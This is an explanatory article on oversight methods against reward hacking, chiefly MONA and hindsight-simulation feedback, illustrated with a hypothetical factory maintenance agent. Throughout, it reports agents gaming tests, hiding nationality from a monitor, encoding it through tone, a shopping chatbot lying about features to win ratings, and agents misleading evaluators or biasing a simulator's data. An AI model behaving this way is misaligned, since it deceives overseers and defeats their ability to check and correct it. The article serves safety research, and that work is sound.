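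The agents also sometimes wrote programs that recognized each test and returned its expected answer. This takes only one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it. The researchers discouraged it by penalizing long programs.

Another experiment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent summarized a loan application, and a monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

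The ordinarily trained agent scored higher than that while almost never triggering the monitor. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalizing them. The ordinarily trained agent still concealed the information, so the penalty probably hadn't caused the concealment.

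A third language-model experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried some forms of collusion but didn't settle on any, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent.

### How hacking grows with the horizon

Developers can also choose something between MONA and ordinary training, by letting the agent optimize over M steps and using approval for everything after that. Counting so that M = 1 is MONA, the agent maximizes

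E[ rᴵᵢ + γrᴵᵢ₊₁ + … + γᴹ⁻¹rᴵₖ + rᴬₖ ]

where k = i + M − 1 is the last step within the horizon. A lower discount factor would make distant rewards fade gradually, but this rule gives nearby rewards their usual weight and cuts off the rest. The separation isn't complete when M is greater than 1, because rewards beyond the horizon still shape how the agent acts at its later steps, and those actions affect the rewards within it.

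Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in Camera Dropbox, a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both.

The main version uses value iteration, a method that calculates the best action without a neural network. It starts by valuing every state at zero. Each update then sets a state's value to the highest available sum of the next reward and the following state's value. After M updates, the values reflect only rewards within M steps. The approval comes from the expected future reward of a policy that delivers only one box. That policy wouldn't exploit a blocked camera, so blocking the camera earns no extra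 approval.

With accurate approval and M = 1, the agent delivered one box. As the horizon grew, there were more starting positions from which it blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. It still did the task without hacking over a range of horizons, which Lindner put at roughly 5 to 15 steps in the interview, but larger errors narrowed that range. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, hacking began only at longer horizons.

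In a version with a neural network, the researchers started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made the agent stop. This shows that MONA can remove an existing habit as well as prevent a new one.

Random errors are fairly harmless, as Lindner acknowledged to Filan, because they are unlikely to keep favouring the same hack. The experiments didn't test systematic errors, such as those of a panel that trusts every tidy report.

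### Choosing the size of a step

The supervisor decides what counts as one step, and that choice determines how much MONA can prevent. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. Lindner gives the example of letting an agent work for an hour and judging its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. As agents become more capable, they can do more harm in a single step, so the safe size will probably shrink. Finding it will require analyzing how the agent could cause harm and testing how well the overseer judges steps of different lengths.

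If the maintenance agent submits a single plan for the year, the new alarm level and the skipped services belong to the same step, and MONA can't separate them. If it submits every work order separately, the engineers can examine each one, but they may approve forty small cost cuts that they would have rejected as a package. It might be a reasonable compromise to rate the work orders in monthly packages and to rate any change to alarms, sensors or inspections separately.

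An agent with a shorter horizon isn't always safer, nor is it always worse at its task. Suppose an agent must choose between two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100, the other with −1, 10 and −100. If it looks one step ahead, it takes the first path and ends up with 91 points. With a horizon of two steps, it compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. With three steps, it chooses correctly again. Carroll and colleagues found similar reversals in whether influence benefits an agent. Farquhar and colleagues don't guarantee that a short horizon rules out a given hack, because an agent can make the preparations for it by chance while pursuing something else. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for the hack.

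### Six ways to construct approval

The overseer can base approval on anything from a private guess to the real outcome. Farquhar and colleagues describe six possibilities, listed here in roughly decreasing order of safety. As approval depends more on outcomes, the agent can learn to earn more reward, but some of that reward may come from hacks that nobody understands.

| Source of approval | Example in the factory | What the supervisor gives up |
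|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the job themselves after this action | An engineer approves a skip if it fits the plan she would follow | Any plan the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | An engineer estimates future breakdown costs with the agent in charge | Good plans whose value the overseer can't see |
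| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | A prediction market forecasts the panel's verdict | Confidence that a good forecast reflects good methods |
| The overseer finishes the job, in a simulator or in reality, and rates the result | An engineer runs a simulated factory for two years after the skip | Protection against hacks that the agent nudges the overseer into completing |
| The agent finishes the job in a simulator | The agent runs the simulated factory itself | Most of MONA's protection, except against hacks that need features the simulator lacks |
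| The overseer replays the real outcome and credits each action as ordinary training would | The panel waits two years and divides its verdict among the actions | All of MONA's protection |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer's own estimate of how useful an action is will often be the right basis for approval. People can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have made, so making this estimate is easier for the overseer than planning the whole job. The main language-model experiments used this kind of approval. When the researchers instead based approval on simulated outcomes in the loan task, hacking returned.

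When approval is based on a prediction market's price, a more accurate forecast can make the approval worse. Some traders may notice that the agent's briefings are winning over the panel and correctly bet on a favourable verdict. The price will then rise, and the agent will be rewarded for its briefings. The overseer may never learn why the traders were so confident.

Filan points out that overseers mistakenly approve steps toward a hack when they foresee the good result but not the bad way of getting it. If they don't foresee the result, they have no reason to approve the preparations, and if they foresee both the result and the method, they will disapprove. For example, the agent might propose paying a contractor a bonus for every month without a reported breakdown. The engineers correctly predict fewer reports and approve, without realizing that the contractor will simply stop reporting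 breakdowns. Lindner thinks overseers will rarely be in this position if they imagine the consequences themselves, but he agrees that a prediction market could put them there.

### A test with learned approval

People can't rate every action of a busy agent, so developers would probably train a model to predict people's approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the gridworld. One simple model predicted the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another predicted the probability that it would lead to hacking. The agent's reward was the first probability minus the second.

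| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from the original researchers' released data, so they don't replicate the training. The learned-approval figure comes from one run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The agent in that run failed the task about 88 percent of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack, so the zero is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the hacking back.

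Evidence from realistic work is also missing. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to demonstrate MONA in realistic settings but hadn't managed it, partly because reinforcement learning on agents that take many steps was still difficult. The coding and loan experiments had only two steps each and used a model that is far behind those of late 2026. They show that MONA can remove an incentive in simple settings, but not how much it would reduce the useful work a capable agent can do.

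### Good plans that nobody can foresee

The standard example of that drawback is a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning the move, because no overseer would have predicted its value. Filan is less sure, because the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it, and many of the strange openings that Go programs discovered make sense to people who look ten moves ahead. He suggests training a Go program with MONA, using approval from a strong amateur, to see how far it would surpass its overseer.

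In theory, an agent trained with MONA could surpass its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action equals the future reward that an expert would earn by taking over after it. At each step, the agent picks the action that would give the expert the best start. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent earns at least as much expected reward as the expert from any starting point. They also prove that the agent would find a perfect policy if the approval were based on a perfect player. Both proofs assume that the approval is exact, and they concern the specified reward, which may not be what the designers want.

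The drawback is easier to see in the factory. If the engineers overestimate the breakdown risk, the MONA agent performs services that it should have skipped, as it would under initial reward. The engineers can reduce these errors by checking the vibration readings before approving a service. They would still miss out on a better plan if they couldn't understand it even after checking. For routine maintenance, that loss is probably acceptable if it avoids rewarding plans that only look good. It would be more serious for a research agent, whose best ideas may be the ones that experts initially reject.

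### Why short-sighted training can produce a far-sighted agent

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training has a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. An overseer who has to predict the consequences of every action needs to understand more than one who only has to recognize a good result. Ngo also argued that an agent trained on one step at a time may still plan further ahead.

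If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, one can define a reward for ordinary training as

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum covers the actions a′ available there. The reward is the approval for this action minus the discounted value of the best approval available next. Fully successful ordinary training on R leads to the same choices as myopic training on M. If long-term planning helps an agent score well under one method, it therefore helps under the other. To predict what the engineers will say about a skipped service, an agent may have to think through two years of wear on a bearing. An agent that can plan this way might also acquire long-term aims of its own.

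Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't guarantee a harmless agent. MONA removes an incentive that training would otherwise create, but a model may still pursue hacks for reasons it acquired elsewhere. Ngo himself points out that the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence its training. If the agent can raise the panel's later ratings, ordinary training teaches it to seek out situations with inflated ratings, and MONA doesn't. The supervisor has this problem with the factory panel, so MONA keeps its main advantage there.

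Another of Ngo's objections applies even when the overseer judges one step at a time. In Ngo's example, an agent writes a novel paragraph by paragraph for an overseer who wants a bestseller, and it plans to fill the book with propaganda for AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue, and the imagined propaganda influences the rating. Ngo doubts that an overseer could predict well enough to train a capable agent without also being open to this kind of manipulation.

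In the interview with Filan, Lindner answers that such an agent could score well under MONA, but that training is unlikely to produce one. The example starts with an agent that already plans to manipulate the overseer, and MONA gives an ordinary agent little reason to develop such a plan. Filan replies that training could produce one gradually if the overseer approves of small steps towards a result the overseer wrongly expects to like. The objection is stronger for novels and strategy memos, which are themselves persuasive, than for maintenance, where an engineer can estimate how long a bearing will last without imagining what the agent will say about it in two years.

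### The maintenance agent under MONA

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the agents of the time, because developers could still catch most reward hacking by monitoring. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. The factory's supervisor may face such a case, because the monitor is the panel, which the agent briefs every month.

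Each month, the agent would submit a package of work orders. Before the work begins, engineers would record their estimates of how much the package would raise or lower future costs. Training would use only those estimates and the immediate costs, and would treat each package as a separate episode. The briefings would earn no reward, so training would give the agent no incentive to make them more reassuring.

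The explanations that come with the work orders are riskier, because they are part of the same step as the action the engineers are rating. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent explain its action can make single-step hacking more likely. The supervisor can test for this by giving some engineers the sensor data without the explanations. Suppose these engineers put the risk of a breakdown at 28 percent, while those who read the explanations put it at 12 percent. If a breakdown costs $5 million, the skip is worth 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 million dollars by the first group's estimate and 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 million by the second's. If the gap widens as training continues, the agent is probably learning to write more persuasive explanations, although it may also be pointing out facts that the other engineers missed.

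Counting breakdowns provides a slower check. If the engineers approved 40 skips at an estimated risk of 10 percent each, they should expect about four breakdowns, with a standard deviation of 1.9 if the machines fail independently. Twelve breakdowns would be more than four standard deviations above the expected number. The supervisor would then know that the risk estimates were too low, but not whether the agent had misled the engineers or they had misjudged the machines on their own.

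The engineers will want to correct their estimates after such a result. But if they base the corrections on breakdowns of the agent's own machines, their approval starts to depend on outcomes and records that the agent can influence. Using failure rates from similar machines that the agent doesn't maintain would be safer.

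## Showing evaluators simulated outcomes

An engineer who approves a work order has to predict its consequences, and the agent's explanation can distort her prediction. Waiting for the real outcome would remove the need to predict, but it takes two years. Alternatively, the supervisor can have a world model simulate those two years and show the engineer the result before she judges the work order. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method for language models, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

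### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues consider a person who consults an AI system until time k and then acts for another N steps. The result for that person is

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

where sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the person's action and θ stands for the person's preferences. They call U the hindsight value, since nobody can calculate it until the steps have happened.

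Let z be the person's state of mind when the consultation ends. EU(s, z) is the average of U if the world is really in state s and the person acts as someone in state of mind z would. A rating at the end of the consultation reflects the foresight value, while a rating after a simulation reflects the expected hindsight value:

V_foresight = E[ EU(s, z) ], where s follows the person's beliefs, b(s | z)

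V_hindsight = E[ EU(s, z) ], where s follows the world model's beliefs, P_W(s | z_W)

Here z_W is the information the world model has. The formulas differ only in where s comes from. In the foresight formula, the consultation affects both what the person does and what outcome they expect, so an AI system can raise its rating by making people too optimistic. In the hindsight formula, the consultation affects only what the person does.

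In the factory, suppose a reassuring briefing persuades the panel that skipping a service carries a 10 percent risk of a breakdown. The panel authorizes the skip and values it at 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.5 million dollars. After a candid briefing, the panel would have put the risk at 30 percent and ordered the service, which it values at zero, so the agent earns more by reassuring the panel. If the panel instead judges after an accurate simulation, the skip is worth 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 million dollars on average and the service is still worth zero, so the agent earns more by being candid.

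When the risk of a breakdown is 30 percent, seven in ten simulated futures show none, so seeing only one could mislead the panel by luck, just as seeing a single real future could. But a simulator can produce a thousand futures in an afternoon, which reduces the standard error of the estimated risk to about 1.4 percentage points.

### Keeping the consultation out of the simulator

The argument works only if z_W doesn't depend on what the agent told the person. When the world model is a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. If the prompt included the reassuring briefing, the model might predict a low risk because the briefing did, and the simulated outcome would then seem to confirm the agent's claim.

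The simulator still needs the panel's decision as an input, and separating a decision from the argument for it is harder in a factory than in a formula. For example, a work order might read "skip the service, bearing in excellent condition", which combines the two. The supervisor could reduce each order to plain fields, such as the machine, the date and the task, before entering it into the simulator. To test the separation, the supervisor could submit pairs of orders that differ only in their explanations. If the predicted risks differ, the agent's wording is still affecting the predictions.

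### What the theory assumes

Every simulation has to stop somewhere, and Liang and colleagues prove a limit on what stopping early can cost. Suppose the reward at each step always lies between r_min and r_max. Comparing two AI policies on N steps of hindsight then gives a difference in value that is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The error shrinks exponentially as N grows, but the discount factor determines how fast. With monthly steps and γ = 0.9, a two-year simulation misses at most 7 percent of the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.99 it can miss 78 percent, and reducing that to 5 percent requires simulating nearly 25 years. These are worst-case figures, and a simulation of the maintenance plan can stop after two years because the breakdown in that example happens within that time.

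Their theorem extends this limit to people's choices. It assumes an evaluator who prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 with probability σ(β(R₁ − R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the outcomes' total rewards, σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better outcome. This evaluator usually chooses correctly but makes more mistakes when the total rewards are close. With enough steps of hindsight, the evaluator's choices come arbitrarily close to those of someone who could see the whole future.

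The limit covers only the loss from stopping early, and errors in the simulator add to it. The theory also keeps θ fixed, so it assumes the agent can't change what the evaluator cares about. A panel that has learned to count breakdown costs at half would still favour the skip after watching a perfectly accurate simulation. Simulated outcomes can correct the panel's beliefs, but the supervisor still needs the sealed rubric to protect its standards.

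### Training a shopping assistant

In the main experiment a chatbot advises customers in an online shop. One round goes as follows:

1. The researchers put three versions of a product on sale, such as three televisions, and describe their features to the chatbot. The customer can't see the features, and in some versions can't see the prices either.
2. A larger language model plays a customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questions the chatbot.
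3. The customer buys one of the three or nothing.
4. The world model produces the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
5. The customer compares the chatbot with one from another shop and chooses the better service.
6. The researchers train the chatbot on thousands of these choices.

Ordinary RLHF skips the fourth step. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only some facts about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement, while oracle hindsight provides all the information.

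The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each chatbot and tested on 1,200 scenarios. They trained some chatbots with PPO, which fits a reward model to the comparisons and then optimizes the chatbot against it. They trained others with DPO, which optimizes the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

They measured success by the customer's true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores 1 if the customer doesn't care about price. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid, so a customer who pays 200 dollars when the cheapest suitable item costs 150 dollars scores 150/200 = 0.75.

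The results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1, were:

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were very satisfied, but most had bought the wrong product. In one conversation, this chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when both were 4K, and the customer bought the cheaper one. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the three had 8K resolution, and the customer bought nothing.

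The small model's success as a simulator is encouraging, but the shop is easy to simulate. The simulator mainly has to check a purchase against a requirement. It doesn't have to model anything wearing out or other people acting in the meantime.

In the final version of the paper, which appeared in July 2026, Liang and colleagues report similar improvements for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In all three settings, someone asks about hidden features, picks an option and finds out what it was like. The new settings make it less likely that the result is specific to televisions, but they don't test a longer delay before the outcome is known. The effects did carry over to general tests of truthfulness. On questions about whether an answer contained invented information, Llama-3-8B scored 57 percent before this training, 50 percent after training on immediate feedback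 and 58 percent after hindsight training.

A language model gave the training feedback, so the researchers also checked it against people. Thirty participants judged each of ten scenarios, and their majority choice of shop matched the model's every time. With only ten scenarios, though, a model that agreed with the majority just 74 percent of the time would still match it on all ten about once in twenty attempts.

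### The study with 200 participants

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on people. They recruited 200 participants online and randomly assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios and one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants asked about a feature or a price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it, which gave the regret rate.

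| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a supervisor who collected only those would have seen no difference between the one that helped people and the one that misled them. Once buyers learned what they had bought, they judged the hindsight-trained chatbot more favourably, even though its training had used only simulated outcomes.

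The researchers generated the chatbots' replies beforehand, so the 200 participants were reacting to answers in only ten scenarios. The ordinarily trained chatbot gave false information in eight of them and the other chatbot in none. The published significance tests use the number of participants as the sample size, so they overstate how certain the result is for new scenarios. The purchases were imaginary and the study took about five minutes, so it can't show how people would judge an outcome they had lived with for a year.

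### Outcomes the evaluator doesn't see

With partial hindsight, the chatbot could still do well by leaving out information. In a case that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and the other at $770, and a third model's description didn't mention whether its racks adjusted. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only suitable one. The customer bought it and found that the racks did adjust. The true utility was 770/950 = 0.81, but nothing in the simulated outcome revealed the 0.19 lost by not buying the $770 model.

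The maintenance agent could do the same by proposing one acceptable plan and not mentioning a better one. If the panel sees only the chosen plan's outcome, it can't compare that outcome with the alternatives. In the simulator, unlike in a real factory, the supervisor can run several plans from the same starting point, including some the agent didn't suggest, and compare the results.

### The dispute with MONA

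Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback. They classify the flattery that Liang's team tried to reduce as single-step reward hacking, and argue that feedback based on outcomes makes multi-step reward hacking possible again. For future agents far more capable than people, they think it is safer to keep basing approval on foresight and to handle single-step hacks with better oversight.

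The evidence comes from a version of the loan task in which a frozen model, instead of the agent, read the summary and made the decision. The approval given to each summary was the reward earned by the frozen model's decision. The agent still trained on one step at a time and could gain nothing by coordinating with its later self, yet it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. The frozen model responded to the tone, and its decisions again depended on nationality.

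Liang and colleagues' independence condition would not have prevented this. It allows the AI system's words to affect what people do, because advice would otherwise have no effect, and the frozen model stands in for the person who acts on the advice.

It is less clear whether the result counts as multi-step hacking. In a separate test, Farquhar and colleagues gave summaries from an ordinarily trained agent to a frozen model and compared the frozen model's reward with the agent's own. Early in training the difference was small, so the trick needed little coordination between the two steps, and they call it a single-step hack. The agent developed a code that it could read better than the frozen model only later in training. A tone that sways a reader who has never learned the code looks more like the early trick. The distinction matters for the theory of MONA, but a supervisor would want to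 prevent both kinds of hack.

The results don't conflict, because the two settings had different flaws. In the shop, the outcome score was sound but the customer's expectations were unreliable, so revealing the outcome helped. In the loan task, the outcome score itself was faulty, because the researchers had built the data so that using nationality raised it. Simulating a faulty score more accurately only makes it easier to exploit. The shop experiment also gives reason for caution about MONA, because the experiment's baseline, ordinary RLHF on a single consultation, is close to MONA in form and taught the chatbot to lie.

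The factory has both problems. If the agent's briefings understate the wear on a bearing, a simulation of the bearing will correct the panel. But suppose the agent proposes paying the contractor a bonus for each month without a reported breakdown, and the simulator predicts only reported breakdowns. The panel will see two simulated years with no reports and approve the bonus, even if the contractor would be hiding breakdowns. Engineers who had to predict the bonus's effects themselves might at least object.

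### Who judges the simulated future

Hindsight feedback fails in the same way as final reward if the people in the simulated future do the judging. If an advertisement made everyone who saw it obsessed with paperclips, they would be delighted with the result, but people shown a simulation of that result today would reject the advertisement.

The supervisor should therefore show simulated machines to today's panel rather than ask a simulated future panel whether it is satisfied. The simulator's output also needs to stay close to physical facts, such as bearing wear, lost production and injuries. These are safer to simulate than the monthly reports that people in the factory would write, because with those reports the panel would be relying on the judgment of people whom the agent had by then briefed for two years.

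Simulated outcomes are harder to judge when the future is so unfamiliar that today's evaluators can't tell whether it is good. They may then judge it by how happy the simulated people seem. One suggested remedy is to judge a year at a time, so that people in 2028 decide whether 2029 looks acceptable, and people in 2029 decide about 2030. A research agenda might change enough in two years to become this hard to judge, though a factory won't.

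### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose the simulator estimates the breakdown risk at 20 percent when it is really 30. The expected cost of a breakdown is then 0.2 × 5 = 1 million dollars, which equals the saving from skipping the service. Whatever the agent said in its briefings, the simulation no longer shows the expected loss of 0.5 million, so the panel has no reason to prefer the service. At 19 percent, it would prefer to skip it.

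Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator gives the AI system no incentive to manipulate it, because the errors don't depend on what the system says. This is correct for the briefings, which can't change a simulated 20 percent to 15. But the agent also chooses which services to skip, and training can favour skipping those where the simulator is too optimistic.

Suppose twelve machines each have a 30 percent risk. The simulator puts four of them at 10 percent, four at 30 and four at 50, so its estimates are correct on average. The agent skips the four that look safest. The simulation shows a gain of 4 × 0.5 = 2 million dollars, but the factory loses an expected 2 million, even though neither the agent nor anyone else has deceived the panel.

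*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The maintenance simulator meets this definition at 19 percent but not at 20, where it rates the two policies equally. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. For a weaker notion of exploitation, it derives a horizon within which a planner can avoid it.

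*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu et al., 2026) reports a similar result in the board game Diplomacy, where seven players write their orders in secret and all the orders take effect at once. An agent considered up to ten possible moves, a language model predicted the result of each, and the agent chose the move with the best prediction. When the model didn't know the other players' orders, the predicted gain from the chosen move rose with the number of moves considered, but the real gain barely changed. Having more moves to choose from mostly gave the agent more chances to find one that the model overrated.

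The supervisor can reduce the problem by using several simulators and allowing a skip only if they all rate it safe. If three simulators each underestimated the risk for a random third of the machines, all three would underestimate it for only about one machine in 27. But simulators built from the same failure log would tend to make the same mistakes.

### When the agent supplies the simulator's data

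The agent can influence the simulator even if none of its text appears in the simulator's prompt. Suppose the factory's log covers 40 earlier skips, and 12 of them ended in a breakdown, a risk of 30 percent. If the agent has attributed four of those breakdowns to operator error, the simulator's builders will count only 8 out of 40 and put the risk at 20 percent. The simulator excludes the agent's briefings but still relies on its account of events in the log. In the terms of the path test, a path runs from the policy through the log and the simulator to the verdict.

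An agent can also bias the data while keeping honest records. If it skips services only on the newest machines, few of the skipped services in the log will be followed by breakdowns, and a simulator that ignores the machines' ages will predict that old machines rarely break down after a skipped service either.

Freezing the simulator before the agent starts prevents both problems, as long as its data come from before the agent's time or from other factories. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender system with rewards from a frozen model of users' behaviour. The model can try different items on the same user history, which is difficult in a live service because every item shown changes the user. However, the reward is predicted engagement, so the objection to the loan task also applies here if engagement is a poor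 measure of what users want. A frozen maintenance simulator would become outdated as the factory bought new machines.

### How accurate longer simulations are

None of the experiments on hindsight feedback simulated anything close to a year of events, but some recent simulators cover long periods. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) simulates 36 weeks of people's exercise, using models of 28 participants in a trial. The researchers validated the simulator by counting how many of the trial's measurements fell within the range that covered 95 percent of simulated results. This check is sensible, but a simulator with very wide ranges could pass it, and matching the trial on which the models were based is easier than predicting what new people will do.

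Small errors matter more in long simulations because each step starts from the result of the last. If a simulator has a 99 percent chance of getting each week right and never recovers from a mistake, it has only a 35 percent chance of still being right after 104 weeks. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews remedies such as combining several models and limiting how far ahead they predict, and concludes that they help but none eliminates the problem. In *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), eight video and world models carried out the same nine rounds of actions, and most fell below 75 percent in consistency after the fifth or sixth round.

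The simulator that is most accurate over one step may not be the best one to use. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model in a simple navigation task. Over short distances, planning worked better with the versions that had smaller one-step errors, but over longer distances, planning with the two most accurate versions did worse than taking random actions. With only three versions, the study couldn't rule out that the difference was due to how much context each version used.

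Prediction is even harder when the outcome depends on other people's hidden plans. Ni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the next board in the game Diplomacy, using 20,000 examples, half with every player's orders and half with only one player's. It predicted the board perfectly 65 percent of the time with all the orders and 21 percent with one player's. When it predicted five turns in a row, building on its own predictions, it scored 94 out of 100 for placing units correctly with all the orders and 55 without them. The larger GPT-6 Sol, which they did not train on the game, scored 83 and 54. Hidden plans should cause less error in a simulator of bearing wear than in a simulator of a whole factory with operators, contractors and a panel.

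Some outcomes depend on people, and a simulated person can seem convincing but behave unrealistically. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked language models to play students with a particular misconception. The models could produce reasoning that fitted the misconception, but after feedback they dropped the misconception and solved the problem afresh, whether or not the feedback addressed it. A simulated operator with the same fault would reject a misleading instruction that a real operator would follow, so the simulation would understate the harm.

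Predicting an outcome directly may work better than simulating each step towards it. Ni and colleagues also tested predictions of prices on Polymarket, a betting market, and their trained models did better when forecasting the price 24 hours ahead directly than when simulating it hour by hour. For the maintenance agent, a direct estimate of the chance of a breakdown within two years may be more reliable than a detailed story of the factory's next hundred weeks. The story is more persuasive than the estimate, even if it is less reliable, so showing it to the panel calls for caution.

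Whichever the supervisor chooses, someone has to compare it with real breakdowns. Skipping breaks even at a risk of 20 percent. Distinguishing a true risk of 30 percent from that by two standard errors takes 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² = 84 real skips. The panel needed the same number to judge the policy directly, because it was asking the same question. The simulator therefore saves time only if those 84 cases already exist, in records from before the agent arrived or from comparable machines elsewhere. If they don't, the engineers should see a range instead of a single figure. A range of 20 to 40 percent puts the value of a skip between zero and a loss of 1 million dollars, which is precise enough to reject skipping.

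## Crediting earlier actions when the verdict arrives late

Even an honest verdict on real outcomes arrives as a single score for everything the agent did. Take an agent that acts once a day for a year, and let each action add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the yearly score, independently of the others. The noise in the total then has a variance of 365. An engineer wants to know whether a different action on 1 March would have raised the score by 0.5, so she compares years with the old action to years with the new one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, she needs

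n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 365 / 0.5² ≈ 23,000

year-long runs in each group. With a separate score for each day, the noise from the other 364 days drops out, and about 63 runs per group are enough.

Discounting shrinks the signal as well. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a reward a year away counts for 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.5 percent, of its value, so a breakdown costing $5 million a year from now counts about as much as a $130,000 bill today. Developers can remove the discount by setting the factor to 1, but this doesn't remove the noise.

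### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning has two basic ways of estimating what an action is worth, and delay harms them differently. Monte Carlo learning waits until the end of a run, adds up the rewards that followed the action, and averages these totals over many runs. With enough runs, the average approaches the action's true value, but each total also includes the effects of chance events after the action, which is why the engineer needs 23,000 years.

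Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models, works much like this. It runs the model several times on the same task and credits every action in a run with the run's score minus the group's average. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) points out that a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

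Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the end. It keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from each state s, and corrects it as soon as the agent reaches the next state s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward received along the way, and the learning rate α sets how far one surprise moves the estimate. If in January the factory seems on course for 6 points, but in February it seems on course for only 5, the January estimate can be lowered without waiting for December.

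The weakness is that this method adjusts early estimates toward later ones, which start out wrong. For example, suppose all twelve monthly estimates start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and a reward of 1 point arrives after each December. In the first year, only December's estimate changes, rising to 0.1. In the second year, November's rises to 0.01. January's estimate doesn't change until the twelfth year, when it rises by a trillionth of a point.

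Developers can avoid waiting twelve years by replaying old records and passing part of each surprise back several steps at once. But Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. They also proved that in Monte Carlo learning, a single delayed reward can raise the variance of exponentially many estimates.

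### Moving the reward back to its cause

Their remedy, also called RUDDER, pays out the final score earlier, at the steps that seem to have caused it. A neural network reads completed runs and learns to predict the final score after every step. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction:

credit for step t = (predicted score after step t) − (predicted score after step t − 1)

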